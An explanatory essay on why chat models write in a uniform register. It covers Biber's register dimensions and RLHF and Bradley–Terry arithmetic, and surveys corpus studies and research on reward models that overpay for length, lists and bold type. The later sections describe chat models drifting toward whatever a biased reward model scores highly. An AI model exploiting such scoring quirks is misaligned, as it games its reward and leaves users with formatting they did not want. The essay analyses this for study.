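# Why chat models write in one register, and what preference data has to do with it

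## What register is, and how a chat model acquires its manner of writing

Chat models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are language models trained to answer people in a dialogue. People use them to look things up and to draft emails, letters and stories. A common complaint is that the results read alike whatever the occasion, with headings, lists and the even tone of a reference article. In *Excessive Bullet Point Formatting Issue in ChatGPT Responses*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, Sam complains that requests for formal letters and other continuous prose come back with bullet points, sometimes even after an explicit request for paragraphs. Users then have to ask for another version or remove the bullets by hand. A later reply reports the same problem with an email that ChatGPT 5.2 drafted.

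A forum thread cannot show how often this happens, but it does illustrate the failure. The content of such a letter may be perfectly good. Sam does not object to lists in general, since the complaint, a bug report, is itself a numbered list. Linguists use the concept of register to describe how the language people use varies with the occasion, which helps explain why a list can suit a bug report but spoil a letter.

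### Register, genre, style and formatting

A register is the variety of language used in a particular kind of situation, such as conversation, news reporting or academic writing. The situation includes who is addressing whom, for what purpose and in what medium. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, the linguists Biber and Conrad analyze a register by describing its situation, identifying the words and structures that recur in its texts, and explaining the language by the situation. In their example, face-to-face conversation, at least two people share a time and a place, all of them speak, and they talk mostly about their own lives or whatever is in front of them, so "I", "we", "you" and questions are common. A news reporter addresses no particular reader and normally has no reason to include personal feelings, so these forms are much less common in news reports.

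Biber and Conrad use "genre" for the conventions that make up a complete text. A genre feature may occur only once, often at the beginning or the end. Sam's post opens with "Hello" and closes with "Best regards", and deleting both would not change the register of the sentences in between. Biber and Conrad use "style" for features that run all through a text, as register features do, but that reflect taste, such as the habits of one novelist or literary period.

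Formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type, is part of a text's layout rather than its grammar. Chat models produce it in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which a hash sign at the start of a line marks a heading, a hyphen marks a list item, and pairs of asterisks around a word make it bold. The chat interface displays these characters as formatting, but someone who pastes the answer into an email program that doesn't support Markdown will see the raw hash signs and asterisks.

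Register and formatting can vary independently. A letter written in paragraphs may still read like a report, and a chatty message to a friend may include a list of things to bring. So removing the bullets might not have been enough to give Sam a letter.

A model shows register insensitivity when its style changes less between situations than a competent human writer's would. This is a claim about variation, so no single text can establish it. A model could not avoid the problem by writing neutral, average English, either. *Register as a predictor of linguistic variation* (Biber, 2012) argues that average usage describes no register. In one of Biber's examples, English speakers can keep or drop "that" in a sentence like "I thought (that) you did it". In samples of 1,000 such clauses from each register, speakers dropped "that" 86 percent of the time in conversation, while writers dropped it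 27 percent of the time in newspapers and 6 percent in academic prose. The mean of the three rates is about 40 percent, which does not match any of the registers.

Biber warns that these percentages measure a preference between two forms, which is different from the rate at which a form occurs in running text. Academic writers nearly always keep "that" in such clauses, but they write fairly few of them, and readers meet the kept "that" far more often in newspapers. The method researchers now apply to chat models uses rates.

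### Biber's features and dimensions

Biber set out that method, multi-dimensional analysis, in a 1988 book, and Biber and Egbert (2024) summarise it in *Exploring Fictional Styles along Universal Dimensions of Register Variation*. Biber used two collections of British English, covering 15 kinds of writing and six kinds of speech, and added personal and professional letters. A program counted 67 features in each text, including tenses, pronouns, contractions, passives, hedges, many types of subordinate clause, and a few measures of vocabulary such as average word length. Lancaster University's *Multidimensional analysis instructions* list all 67, and none of them covers bullets, headings or bold text. Some researchers also remove layout before they start. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) found that seven chat models all differed measurably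 from human writers, but they had replaced every line break in their web texts with a space. A dimension score therefore measures grammar and vocabulary, and studies of formatting need separate counts.

Sixty-seven numbers per text are too many to interpret one by one, and many of them are correlated. A text with a lot of contractions usually has a lot of "you" and not many nouns. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that would account for the correlations between all the features. Each feature has a loading on each factor, which shows how closely the feature follows the factor and in which direction. The University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English*, a teaching page, reproduces Biber's loadings. On the first factor, "private" verbs such as "believe" and "know" have a loading of 0.96, contractions 0.90 and second-person pronouns 0.86. Prepositions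 have a loading of −0.54 and nouns −0.80, so they tend to be less frequent where the other features are more frequent. Analysts disregard weak loadings; Lancaster University uses a cut-off of 0.35 in either direction.

The statistical analysis produces unnamed groups of features. The analyst names each group by asking what communicative purpose its features share, then checks whether the registers fall along the scale where that interpretation would put them. Private verbs, contractions and "you" suit people who are talking in real time and expressing attitudes, while nouns, prepositions and long words pack information into text that someone has had time to edit. Biber therefore called the first dimension "involved versus informational production". Researchers commonly work with six dimensions.

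| Dimension | Some features that raise the score | Registers with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved versus informational production | private verbs, contractions, "you" | telephone and face-to-face conversation |
| 2. Narrative versus non-narrative discourse | past tense, third-person pronouns | all kinds of fiction |
| 3. Explicit versus situation-dependent reference | relative clauses with "who" or "which", nouns made from verbs | official documents, professional letters |
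| 4. Overt expression of persuasion | infinitives, "will" and "would", "if" clauses | professional letters, editorials |
| 5. Abstract versus non-abstract information | passives, linking words such as "however" | academic prose, official documents |
| 6. Elaboration of information in real time | "that" clauses after verbs, "this" and "those" | prepared and spontaneous speeches |

Most studies leave out a seventh factor, academic hedges such as "seem" and "appear", because it is so weak. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) prints the two ends of Dimension 3 the other way round from other papers.

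The names depend on an analyst's interpretation, but the first dimension is well supported. Biber and Egbert report that nearly every later study has found a similar one, including studies of speech alone and of writing alone, and studies of Spanish, Korean, Somali and Czech. In the 1988 material, the register of a text accounts for 84 percent of the variation in Dimension 1 scores. The later dimensions rest on fewer features and, according to the University of Bamberg's page, are harder to interpret.

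On Dimension 1, face-to-face conversation averages about 35, personal letters about 20, general fiction close to zero and academic prose about −15. Personal letters are closer to conversation than to most other writing, so the scale does not simply separate speech from writing. Professional letters, like the formal one Sam wanted, score a little below zero on Dimension 1, rank second to official documents in explicit reference, and score highest for overt persuasion, which makes sense because people usually write them to get something done. A draft written like an encyclopaedia entry could be correct in every detail and still lack the "would", "must" and "if" that letter-writers use to argue a case.

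### A dimension score by hand

The University of Bamberg's *Dimension scores* sets out the arithmetic, which is simple. First, one standardises each feature by subtracting its average rate across the corpus from its rate in the text and dividing the result by the standard deviation. A value of 1.0 then means one standard deviation above average, whether the feature is common, like nouns, or rare, like "wh" questions. Then one adds the values for features with positive loadings and subtracts the values for those with negative loadings.

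The example below compares a long chat message to a friend with a paragraph from an encyclopaedia. It assumes that only four features count towards Dimension 1, and all its figures are invented. Rates are per 1,000 words, and "z" is the standardised value.

| Feature (sign of loading) | Corpus mean | Standard deviation | Message: rate | Message: z | Encyclopaedia: rate | Encyclopaedia: z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
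| Contractions (+) | 15 | 15 | 45 | 2.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Second-person pronouns (+) | 10 | 10 | 35 | 2.5 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Nouns (−) | 180 | 40 | 120 | −1.5 | 280 | 2.5 |
| Prepositions (−) | 110 | 20 | 80 | −1.5 | 140 | 1.5 |

The message scores 2.0 + 2.5 − (−1.5) − (−1.5) = 7.5, and the encyclopaedia paragraph −1.0 − 1.0 − 2.5 − 1.5 = −6.0. Three of the message's 7.5 points come from having few nouns and prepositions. A text with the contractions and "you" of the message but the nouns and prepositions of the encyclopaedia would score 2.0 + 2.5 − 2.5 − 1.5 = 0.5, far below the message. By this measure, adding friendly wording to dense sentences does not produce a conversational register.

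A real Dimension 1 score uses 28 features and needs more text than a single chat message usually contains. Nieth and colleagues used passages of about 400 words because the counts become stable at around that length. Sources also differ on the last step. The University of Bamberg's page adds the standardised values without weighting, whereas Nieth and colleagues describe a sum weighted by Biber's loadings, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same method.

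### From base model to chat model

A chat model begins as a base model, which is trained only to continue text. Its training material contains letters, novels, manuals and forum posts, and it can continue whatever text it is given in the same style. Milička and colleagues gave a range of models the first 500 words of human texts. The base models continued the texts. The chat models tended to treat the extract as a problem to solve, answering questions in it, summarising it or rating it, until the researchers added an instruction to continue in the same manner and style.

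Post-training, the later training that turns a base model into a chat model, accounts for that difference. It usually starts with demonstrations. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to produce those answers in the same way that it learned to continue any other text. Nieth and colleagues report about 4 million examples for Apertus, an open model, and over 10 million for Meta's Llama 3.3. The model picks up whatever manner prevails in the demonstrations before anyone has compared two answers.

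The next step is to collect comparisons, for which Lambert gives two reasons in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. A rater sees a prompt and two answers and marks a preference, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers then typically reduce the mark to a plain choice, so strong and faint preferences count the same. The labeled pairs are the preference data. In mathematics, a program can label the pairs by checking which answer is correct, but no such check exists for the tone of a letter.

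A preference label ranks an answer only against the other answer in its pair. Lambert points out that both answers may be wrong and the model can still learn from the comparison. Similarly, if both drafts of a letter use bullets, the label doesn't indicate whether bullets belong there. Developers prefer to collect pairs from the model they are training, or from closely related models, because such data work better. If that model already tends to write in lists, few pairs will compare a list with prose unless someone deliberately creates them.

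Outsiders can check little of this directly. Collecting human preferences costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully public human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. But Lambert lists verbosity and formatting habits among the biases known to enter such data.

### Reward models and the arithmetic of preference

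Preference data cover a limited set of answers, and training needs a verdict on every new answer the model writes. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer to a prompt a score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which takes its name from two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

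Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between them. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. Only the gap matters, since adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If 60 percent of raters choose A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41, whether the majority felt strongly or hardly cared.

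In the last stage, policy optimisation, the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for the model under training, seen as a rule for choosing what to do.) A reward model is trustworthy only for answers similar to those it learned from, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each prompt, training then aims to maximise

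average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

where the divergence, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old, and β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

The proof uses p for the new probability of an answer, q for the old one and r for its reward. The objective is the average of r − β log(p/q) over answers drawn from p. Since r equals β log exp(r/β), this expression equals −β log(p / (q exp(r/β))). Up to a constant, its average is −β times the divergence between p and the distribution proportional to q exp(r/β). A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best p is the distribution proportional to q exp(r/β).

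The exponential turns a small gap in reward into a large gap in behaviour. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a starting model answers a certain prompt with a list 20 percent of the time and with prose otherwise, and that 60 percent of raters prefer the list. The reward gap is 0.41. With β at 1, the odds of a list rise by a factor of 1.5, and lists make up 27 percent of answers. With β at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and lists make up about 94 percent.

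Training aims for the highest average score, so the model learns to give the slightly better-scoring kind of answer nearly every time, rather than writing lists six times in ten to match the raters' preferences. Only the penalty limits this, and a small β makes the penalty weak. In the example, the 40 percent of raters who wanted prose would see it in about one answer in fifteen.

The example is idealised. Lists do not all score alike, training runs stop before reaching the optimum, and whether a given β is small or large depends on the scale of the rewards. These details do not change the direction of the effect.

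The formula does not, however, force a model into a single register, because it applies to each prompt separately. If the reward model scored prose higher for letters and lists higher for bug reports, the same formula would make the model's letters and bug reports less alike. One register can win everywhere only if the reward model favors it across situations, or if the starting model produces the alternative so rarely that multiplying its probability makes little difference. Explanations of the uniform register differ mainly over which of these conditions holds, and why.

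### Direct preference optimisation and LLM judges

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation. This method rearranges the formula above so that the reward of an answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula because both answers respond to the same prompt. Developers can then train the chat model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Nieth and colleagues list a version of this method for the Llama models they tested. In theory, direct preference optimisation has the same optimum as the two-stage route, so it magnifies small preferences in the same way.

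The rater can also be an LLM judge, a language model that receives a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Developers use such judges to label training pairs and to compare finished models. Lambert reports that many teams new to this kind of training skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models, because collecting human judgements from scratch is so laborious. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the preferences for the newest chat models came from people.

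## What corpus studies find when chat models write in different registers

To test a model for register insensitivity, researchers need human and model texts on comparable topics in at least two registers. They can then check whether the model's texts differ between registers as much as the human texts do.

How researchers prompt the model also matters. Some give it the opening of a human text and ask it to continue in the same style, so it has an example to follow. Others describe the situation or just name the kind of text, and the model has to infer what language would suit it. The second method is closer to ordinary use, since people who want a letter to their landlord rarely paste in part of a similar letter first.

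### Essays and encyclopaedia entries by ChatGPT-3.5

Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of two registers in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*. They collected 50 essays by college students and the opening paragraphs of 50 Wikipedia entries. In November 2023 they had ChatGPT-3.5 write essays and entries on the same topics, using two sets of prompts. OpenAI has replaced that model several times since, so the numbers come from an old system.

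They first counted 27 common function words, such as "the", "of", "that" and "not". These words carry grammar rather than topic, so essays on different subjects can have similar rates. They then condensed the 27 rates into two scales using principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis. On each scale, they compared the essays with the entries using a rank test, which counts how many of the 2,500 possible pairs of one essay and one entry have the essay scoring higher.

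Human essays usually scored higher than human entries on the first scale and lower on the second. The table below converts the published statistics into the share of pairs that follow this order. A writer who wrote both registers the same way would get about 50 percent.

| Texts | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 98% | 92–94% |
| ChatGPT-3.5, asked for 1,000 words | 52% | 60% |
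| ChatGPT-3.5, no length given | 93% | 59% |

When the prompts asked for 1,000 words, the model's essays and entries did not differ detectably on the first scale (p = .697). With the other prompts, the model separated the registers nearly as reliably as people did on the first scale (p < .001), but barely separated them on the second. The paper reports p = .032 for the second scale, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to a p-value of about .10.

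ChatGPT adjusted its writing to the assignment, but its essays remained too encyclopaedic. Even with the better prompts, they scored about the same as human Wikipedia entries, and its own entries scored even further from human essays.

The word "argumentative" may have made the difference, rather than the request for 1,000 words. One prompt began "Write a college argumentative essay", the other "Pretend to be a college student and write a 1,000-word essay". Dentella and colleagues regard these as two wordings of one request, but the human essays were argumentative, and only the first prompt specifies that. The model may not have inferred it from "college student" and "essay". Two prompts and one model are too few to settle this.

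The longer texts were also analysed for 20 of Biber's grammatical features. In information density, both sets of ChatGPT texts resembled the human Wikipedia entries, whereas the students used more pronouns and auxiliary verbs. The vocabulary showed a similar difference. Eighteen of ChatGPT's 50 most frequent words were content words, such as "ethical", "challenges" and "impact", while the human list had two, "people" and "other".

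Within each register, ChatGPT's texts varied on the function-word scales about as much as the human texts, which had many different authors. But they differed less between registers than the human texts did. Dentella and colleagues also draw a conclusion about whether the model understands what a writer intends, which is a separate question.

### Continuing a human text

ChatGPT-3.5 might have done better with a sample to imitate. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave samples to six models from the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families. They built two corpora, each from 12,000 human texts that ranged from speech and television scripts to academic articles. They showed each model about 500 words of each text, asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the author's own next 500 words.

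In the main corpus, GPT-4o used present participial clauses (like the second half of "She left, slamming the door") 5.3 times as often as the human writers. It used nominalizations (nouns such as "development" and "robustness") 2.1 times as often, and passives that name no agent about half as often. The base versions of Llama 3 stayed near the human rates, but the chat versions did not, and larger models were no closer than smaller ones. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23 percent of GPT-4o's texts, though the corpus includes news and academic articles.

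Those figures pool all the registers. Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, drew 100 passages from each of the six registers in the main corpus. For each passage, a program compared the author's continuation with GPT-4o's and picked the one closer in style to the opening. It picked the author's in every podcast transcript and in 95 percent of the film and television scripts, but in only 55 percent of the academic articles, which is close to guessing. So GPT-4o's style was much harder to tell from the author's in academic articles than in podcasts or scripts. The program may also have detected transcribers' habits, so the podcast figure may not be entirely due to register.

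Abbas also asked GPT-4o to identify the human continuation. When the alternative was GPT-4o's own text, it identified the human one correctly in 96 percent of the fiction but only 33 percent of the podcasts, where it usually chose its own text instead.

### A benchmark on Biber's dimensions

Milička and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a benchmark for 16 models. Its texts come from two collections, one English and one Czech, which Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) describe in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*. The English collection starts from 500 samples of contemporary British writing in many genres, each about 2,000 words long. A model is given the first 500 words of a sample, and its continuation can be compared with the 1,500 or so words the human author wrote next. The Czech collection has 676 samples. Some of the human texts may have been in the models' training data, but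 the researchers checked the continuations and found none that reproduced an original.

The benchmark has to allow for the fact that human authors do not keep a perfectly constant style either. On Dimension 1, involved versus informational production, the second parts of the English texts scored 1.5 points lower on average than the first parts. The calculation for each dimension therefore has three steps:

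1. For every text, subtract the score of the model's continuation from the score of the human continuation, and average the results. This is the model's average shift.
2. For every text, subtract the score of the first human part from that of the second, and compute the standard error of these differences. It indicates how precisely the corpus pins down an average difference between two parts of a human text.
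3. Divide the average shift by the standard error.

The division puts all six dimensions in the same unit, so researchers can compare a shift in narrative style with a shift in persuasion. Each model's overall figure is the square root of the sum of the squares of its six results.

The unit is easy to misread because a small average difference can produce a high score. Suppose, with invented figures, that the differences between the two human parts have a standard deviation of 11 points on some dimension. With 500 texts, the standard error of their average is 11 divided by the square root of 500, or about 0.5. A model whose continuations average 5 points away from the human ones would then score about 10, even though 5 points is less than half of the 11 points by which two parts of one human text commonly differ. A high score shows that the model's continuations differ on average from the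 human ones, but a reader of a single text might not notice the difference.

An average shift can also hide register insensitivity. If a model made conversational texts more formal and formal texts more conversational, the two shifts could cancel out and leave an average near zero, even though the registers had become more alike. Only a plot of individual texts would show this. The benchmark includes such plots, but it ranks models by scores based on averages.

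In English, most models shifted towards informational production (Dimension 1) and explicit reference (Dimension 3), often by a lot. They imitated narrative style (Dimension 2) and the real-time elaboration typical of speeches (Dimension 6) well. According to *llm style*, an annotated bibliography that Reinhart maintains, earlier work by Goulart and colleagues (2024) similarly found that GPT-3.5's versions of undergraduate assignments were denser, more explicit and less involved than the students' own.

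On Dimension 5, abstract information, most models moved away from academic prose and its many passives, so chat models don't simply write everything like academic prose. Reinhart and colleagues also found fewer passives in chat models' texts than in human ones, as did Dentella and colleagues. Dentella and colleagues remark that earlier studies of human registers did not regularly find heavy noun phrases combined with few adverbs and passives.

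### Base models and the assistant prompt

The base version of Llama 3.1 had the best overall score in English, with an average shift comparable to the difference between the two parts of a human text. OpenAI's old base model davinci-002 also did very well, especially on explicit reference, where most others failed. This suggests that models can match a register before post-training, whatever the reason for the later decline.

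One comparison in Milička and colleagues' benchmark is between ordinary GPT-3.5 and a version that simply continues text. They call this version a base model in one passage, but they write in their description of the corpora that it had also been trained to follow instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training.

The two versions of Llama 3.1 allow a cleaner comparison. The chat version failed completely on some texts, which all scored around 7.5 on Dimension 4 (overt persuasion) and −30 on Dimension 1, twice as far below zero as academic prose. These texts may simply be botched answers rather than attempts at the right register, although extreme register insensitivity would also produce such a cluster.

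The task suits base models, but the chat models needed an instruction to do it, which also required at least 5,000 words. Part of the chat models' deficit may come from their unfamiliarity with the task.

A single chat model's style can change with its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's message. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 with a short system prompt that asked it to continue the text, and with the long prompt, leaked from OpenAI, that tells the model it is ChatGPT. The long prompt shifted the style of the English texts a great deal, and by similar amounts across text types. With the long prompt, GPT-3.5 wrote more like GPT-4 and GPT-4o than like itself with the short prompt, and it fell to near the bottom of the English ranking.

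The ChatGPT prompt contains no request to continue a text, so the researchers also had to add one, which they placed after each sample. When they put the request before the sample, the model often refused and produced about half as much text as they wanted. The position of the request could therefore explain some of the shift. In Czech, GPT-3.5 ranked in the best quarter with the ChatGPT prompt, so an assistant prompt does not always make imitation worse. The randomness setting used in generation had no systematic effect in either language.

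Czech was much harder for the models than English overall. Claude 3 Opus had the best Czech score, nearly 40, and the worst models in English scored only slightly above that. Some models could not produce usable Czech.

### Describing the situation instead

Nieth and colleagues argue that a continuation test mainly measures what a model learned in pretraining, because the sample it continues already contains the patterns of the register. They therefore gave seven open chat models descriptions instead of text to continue. For a conversation, the description covered the speakers' ages, occupations and relationship, where they were and what they talked about. For a news report, it was a one-sentence summary, and for the introduction of a research paper, it was the title and abstract. The prompts named the kind of text, such as a wikiHow article, but the model had to infer what language goes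 with it.

They compared 600 texts per model and register with 600 human texts from before the release of ChatGPT. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy, treats each text as a point with 67 coordinates, one for each of Biber's features. A formula turns the distance between two points into a similarity, which is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for points far apart. The measure adds the average similarity among the human texts to the average similarity among the model's texts, then subtracts twice the average similarity between a human text and a model's text. If both groups come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero.

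In an invented example, the human texts have an average similarity of 0.60 to one another, the model's texts 0.70, and texts from different groups 0.55. The result is 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.20. This measure detects some differences that comparing the average of each feature would miss. If a model matched the human averages for contractions and nouns but combined them differently within texts, the distance would still be above zero.

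To measure the distance chance alone would produce, the researchers repeatedly drew two separate samples of human texts and compared them. These distances rarely exceeded about 0.0025 in any register. Every model was much further than that from the human texts in every register. As a check, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the same 67 features to tell human texts from the models' texts, a task in which guessing would be right half the time.

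| Register | Source of the human texts | Closest model | Classifier accuracy | Variety of the models' texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | recorded everyday talk | Qwen 3 | 98.8% | above human |
| Academic writing | introductions to computational linguistics papers | Apertus 70B | 95.1% | mostly below human |
| Instructions | wikiHow | Apertus 70B | 92.0% | below human |
| Fiction | stories from an online forum | Qwen 3 | 92.3% | below human |
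| News | BBC articles | Qwen 3 | 95.4% | below human |

Conversation was the hardest register by both measures, and all seven models wrote conversations that were less involved than real ones. This result should be read cautiously, because the human texts are transcripts of spontaneous speech, while the models were told to "write" a conversation. A competent human writer given the same instructions might produce something closer to the dialogue in a play, which also differs from real talk, so a fair test of register insensitivity would have included such writers.

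Compared with people, the models used more ordinary nouns in conversation, fiction and wikiHow articles, but fewer in academic writing. Their noun use therefore differed less between conversation and academic prose than people's did. In all five registers, all the models used longer words than people, and nearly all used more nominalizations and present participial clauses. A model can thus have the same bias in every register and also adjust too little between registers.

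"Variety" in the table is the sum of the variances of the 67 features within one register. It was generally lower for the models than for people in four of the five registers, though two models matched people in academic writing. Low variety is a different shortcoming from register insensitivity, because a model could write 600 nearly identical news reports and 600 nearly identical stories, and the reports could still differ clearly from the stories.

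Adding one, two or three human texts from the register to the prompt helped little. Some models came slightly closer to the human range, and the eight-billion-parameter Llama model improved a lot in fiction and news, but no model reached it. In conversation, that Llama model did better with one example than with two or three.

Four rewordings of the conversation prompt changed the distances but not the ranking of the models. But the main prompts for every register also started the model's answer for it with "Certainly, here is my answer:". That phrase sounds like an assistant rather than a novelist, so it may have pulled the texts towards the assistant's usual manner.

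*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the formality of models' writing, measured by word length, Latin-based vocabulary and similar features, changed with the setting in the prompt, such as a news article, school work or a Reddit post. A prompt with a neutral setting produced texts about as formal as the news and school ones, so models default to a fairly formal register when the user doesn't mention the occasion.

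*Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) reports that four models changed their style when asked to write like people of higher or lower status, but often produced an approximation or a caricature. A model may exaggerate a few conspicuous features while still changing its style too little overall.

People also give chat models their own drafts to revise, so the model has a sample of the style it should match. In the user study from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays that people wrote with a language model had 50 percent fewer pronouns, 14 percent more nouns and 33 percent more adjectives than essays that people wrote alone. In a separate set of essays, even minimal edits by models removed 31 to 56 percent of the pronouns. Human revisers typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5 percent.

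### Newer models and the limits of the evidence

Most of these measurements come from models released between 2023 and 2025. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, examined nine newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They compared the models' chats, coding sessions and school essays with film subtitles, Stack Exchange posts and students' essays. They looked for constructions that slow readers down, which only partly overlap with Biber's features.

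All nine models used rare word combinations more often than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail". In chat, most also strung more nouns together than people did, as in "horror movie soundtrack generator". So dense phrasing in casual conversation is not limited to older models. But film dialogue is an imperfect comparison for typed chat, and the study did not test whether the models' registers differ from one another as much as human registers do.

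The amount of difficult phrasing varies even between successive versions of one model. Clark and colleagues found less of it in Claude Opus 5.5 than in Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons. Newer models may also write with less variety. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* found less varied grammar and vocabulary in news articles by newer chat models than in those by older models without instruction training. Because the two groups differ in both age and training, the comparison can't separate the effects of each.

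Chat models also differ in style from one another. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews by six models formed separate clusters, and some models had a wider stylistic range than others. An article in Scientific American describes chatbots as having individual habits of language, which may change with an update. Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the source of a text, and most of its errors were between two sizes of the same model, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. By contrast, the models in the benchmark by Milička and colleagues usually did not group by company. Compared with human writers, most chat models use denser noun phrases and a less involved style. The size of the difference depends on the model, the prompt and the register, and some models stay very close to human writers on particular dimensions.

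Biber's features leave out formatting, so these studies cannot show whether a model puts lists into letters. The research on format bias covers lists, bold type and length, and any link between it and the corpus findings is an inference. There is some reason to expect a link, because list items are often noun phrases without a verb, and an answer full of them would also have a high noun count. But a reward model that scores lists too highly might explain the bullets in Sam's letters without explaining why ChatGPT-3.5's essays contained so few adverbs.

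## The view that reward models overpay for lists, bold type and length

Bullets, bold type and length are easy to count, so researchers have traced them from the preference data through the reward model into the finished chat model. On this view, the uniform style starts with a scoring error. The reward model adds points for length or formatting beyond what the content merits, and training then produces more of whatever scores well. A reward model has a length bias if it scores longer answers higher even when the extra length adds nothing, and a format bias if it scores lists, bold type or headings higher even when the content is the same.

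Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, add that a small error could have a large effect because it is usually easier to change an answer's format than to improve its quality. A chat model can put almost any answer into bullets, but it can only correct a mistake if it sometimes gets the answer right. They argue that this matters even if people do like lists somewhat, because training would exaggerate that preference in the same way.

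### Why training finds format first

A short calculation makes the argument more precise. A small training step multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(η × reward), where η is the step size, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When η is small, exp(η × reward) is close to 1 + η × reward. For any feature f of an answer, such as its number of bullets, the new average is therefore close to

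(average of f + η × average of (f × reward)) / (1 + η × average reward)

and, leaving out terms in η², this gives

change in the average of f ≈ η × covariance of f and reward

The covariance is over the model's different answers to the same prompt. If a share p of the answers has a feature that adds g points and is unrelated to anything else that earns points, the covariance is p(1 − p)g. So a feature that varies a lot between answers can spread quickly even if it adds few points.

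Suppose, with invented figures, that a model uses a list in half of its answers to a question, and that a list adds 0.3 points to the reward. Two percent of its answers contain a crucial insight, which adds 2 points. The covariance with reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075 for lists and 0.02 × 0.98 × 2 = 0.039 for the insight. At first, the share of answers with lists therefore grows nearly twice as fast as the share with the insight, although the insight is worth almost seven times as much. Sampling makes this worse, because if training draws eight answers per prompt, 85 percent of the batches won't contain the insight, and training can't reinforce it from those batches.

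In theory, the list's advantage over the insight is temporary. At the optimum, the odds of each feature are multiplied by exp(g/β), where g is the reward the feature adds and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The odds of the insight therefore rise far more than the odds of the list. The argument holds only if training stops early or the insight is too rare to appear in the model's samples.

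Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested the covariance formula directly. They retrained a reward model in eight versions that gave higher or lower scores for headings and bold type, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. Before training a small chat model with each version, they used the formula to forecast how its answers would change. They set aside two versions that made many answers run to the length limit. For the other six, they got the direction right for all 20 changes on which their forecasts were consistent, and the formula explained 82 percent of the response after 200 steps. The response levelled off at about half of what the theoretical optimum implies, so training did stop early in this case.

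In mathematics training, too, format changed before reasoning did. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked features inside a model with 1.5 billion parameters. About 86 percent of the strengthening of features happened within the first 50 steps, and the strengthened features mostly represented things like paragraph breaks, new reasoning steps and the marks around formulas. Over another 2,000 steps of training, the share of correct answers, ignoring format, rose from 30 to 41 percent. This supports the claim that models learn format first, but not that reward models overvalue it. The training used no preference data, and the model had a good reason to learn formatting because the strict grading required a particular wrapper around the answer.

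Penalising one superficial feature may just lead the model to learn another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted points for length, and the model's answers became shorter but also overconfident, and less accurate on open-ended questions.

### Length was the first bias to be measured

Shen, Zheng and colleagues plotted the scores of 4,000 answers against their length in *Loose lips sink ships* (2023). Their reward model, trained on Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, generally gave longer answers higher scores. They described length as a shortcut that lets a reward model tell good answers from bad ones without learning what the raters wanted. But the plot alone can't establish this, because it combines answers to many different prompts, and some prompts may get answers that are both longer and better.

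In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing answers to the same prompt. They generated eight answers to each prompt, computed the correlation between length and reward within each set, and averaged the correlations. They did this for three collections of preference data: WebGPT, which has human judgements of long answers to general questions; Stack, which has technical questions and upvotes; and RLCD, which has dialogues with better and worse answers that a model was instructed to write.

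| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer is longer | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
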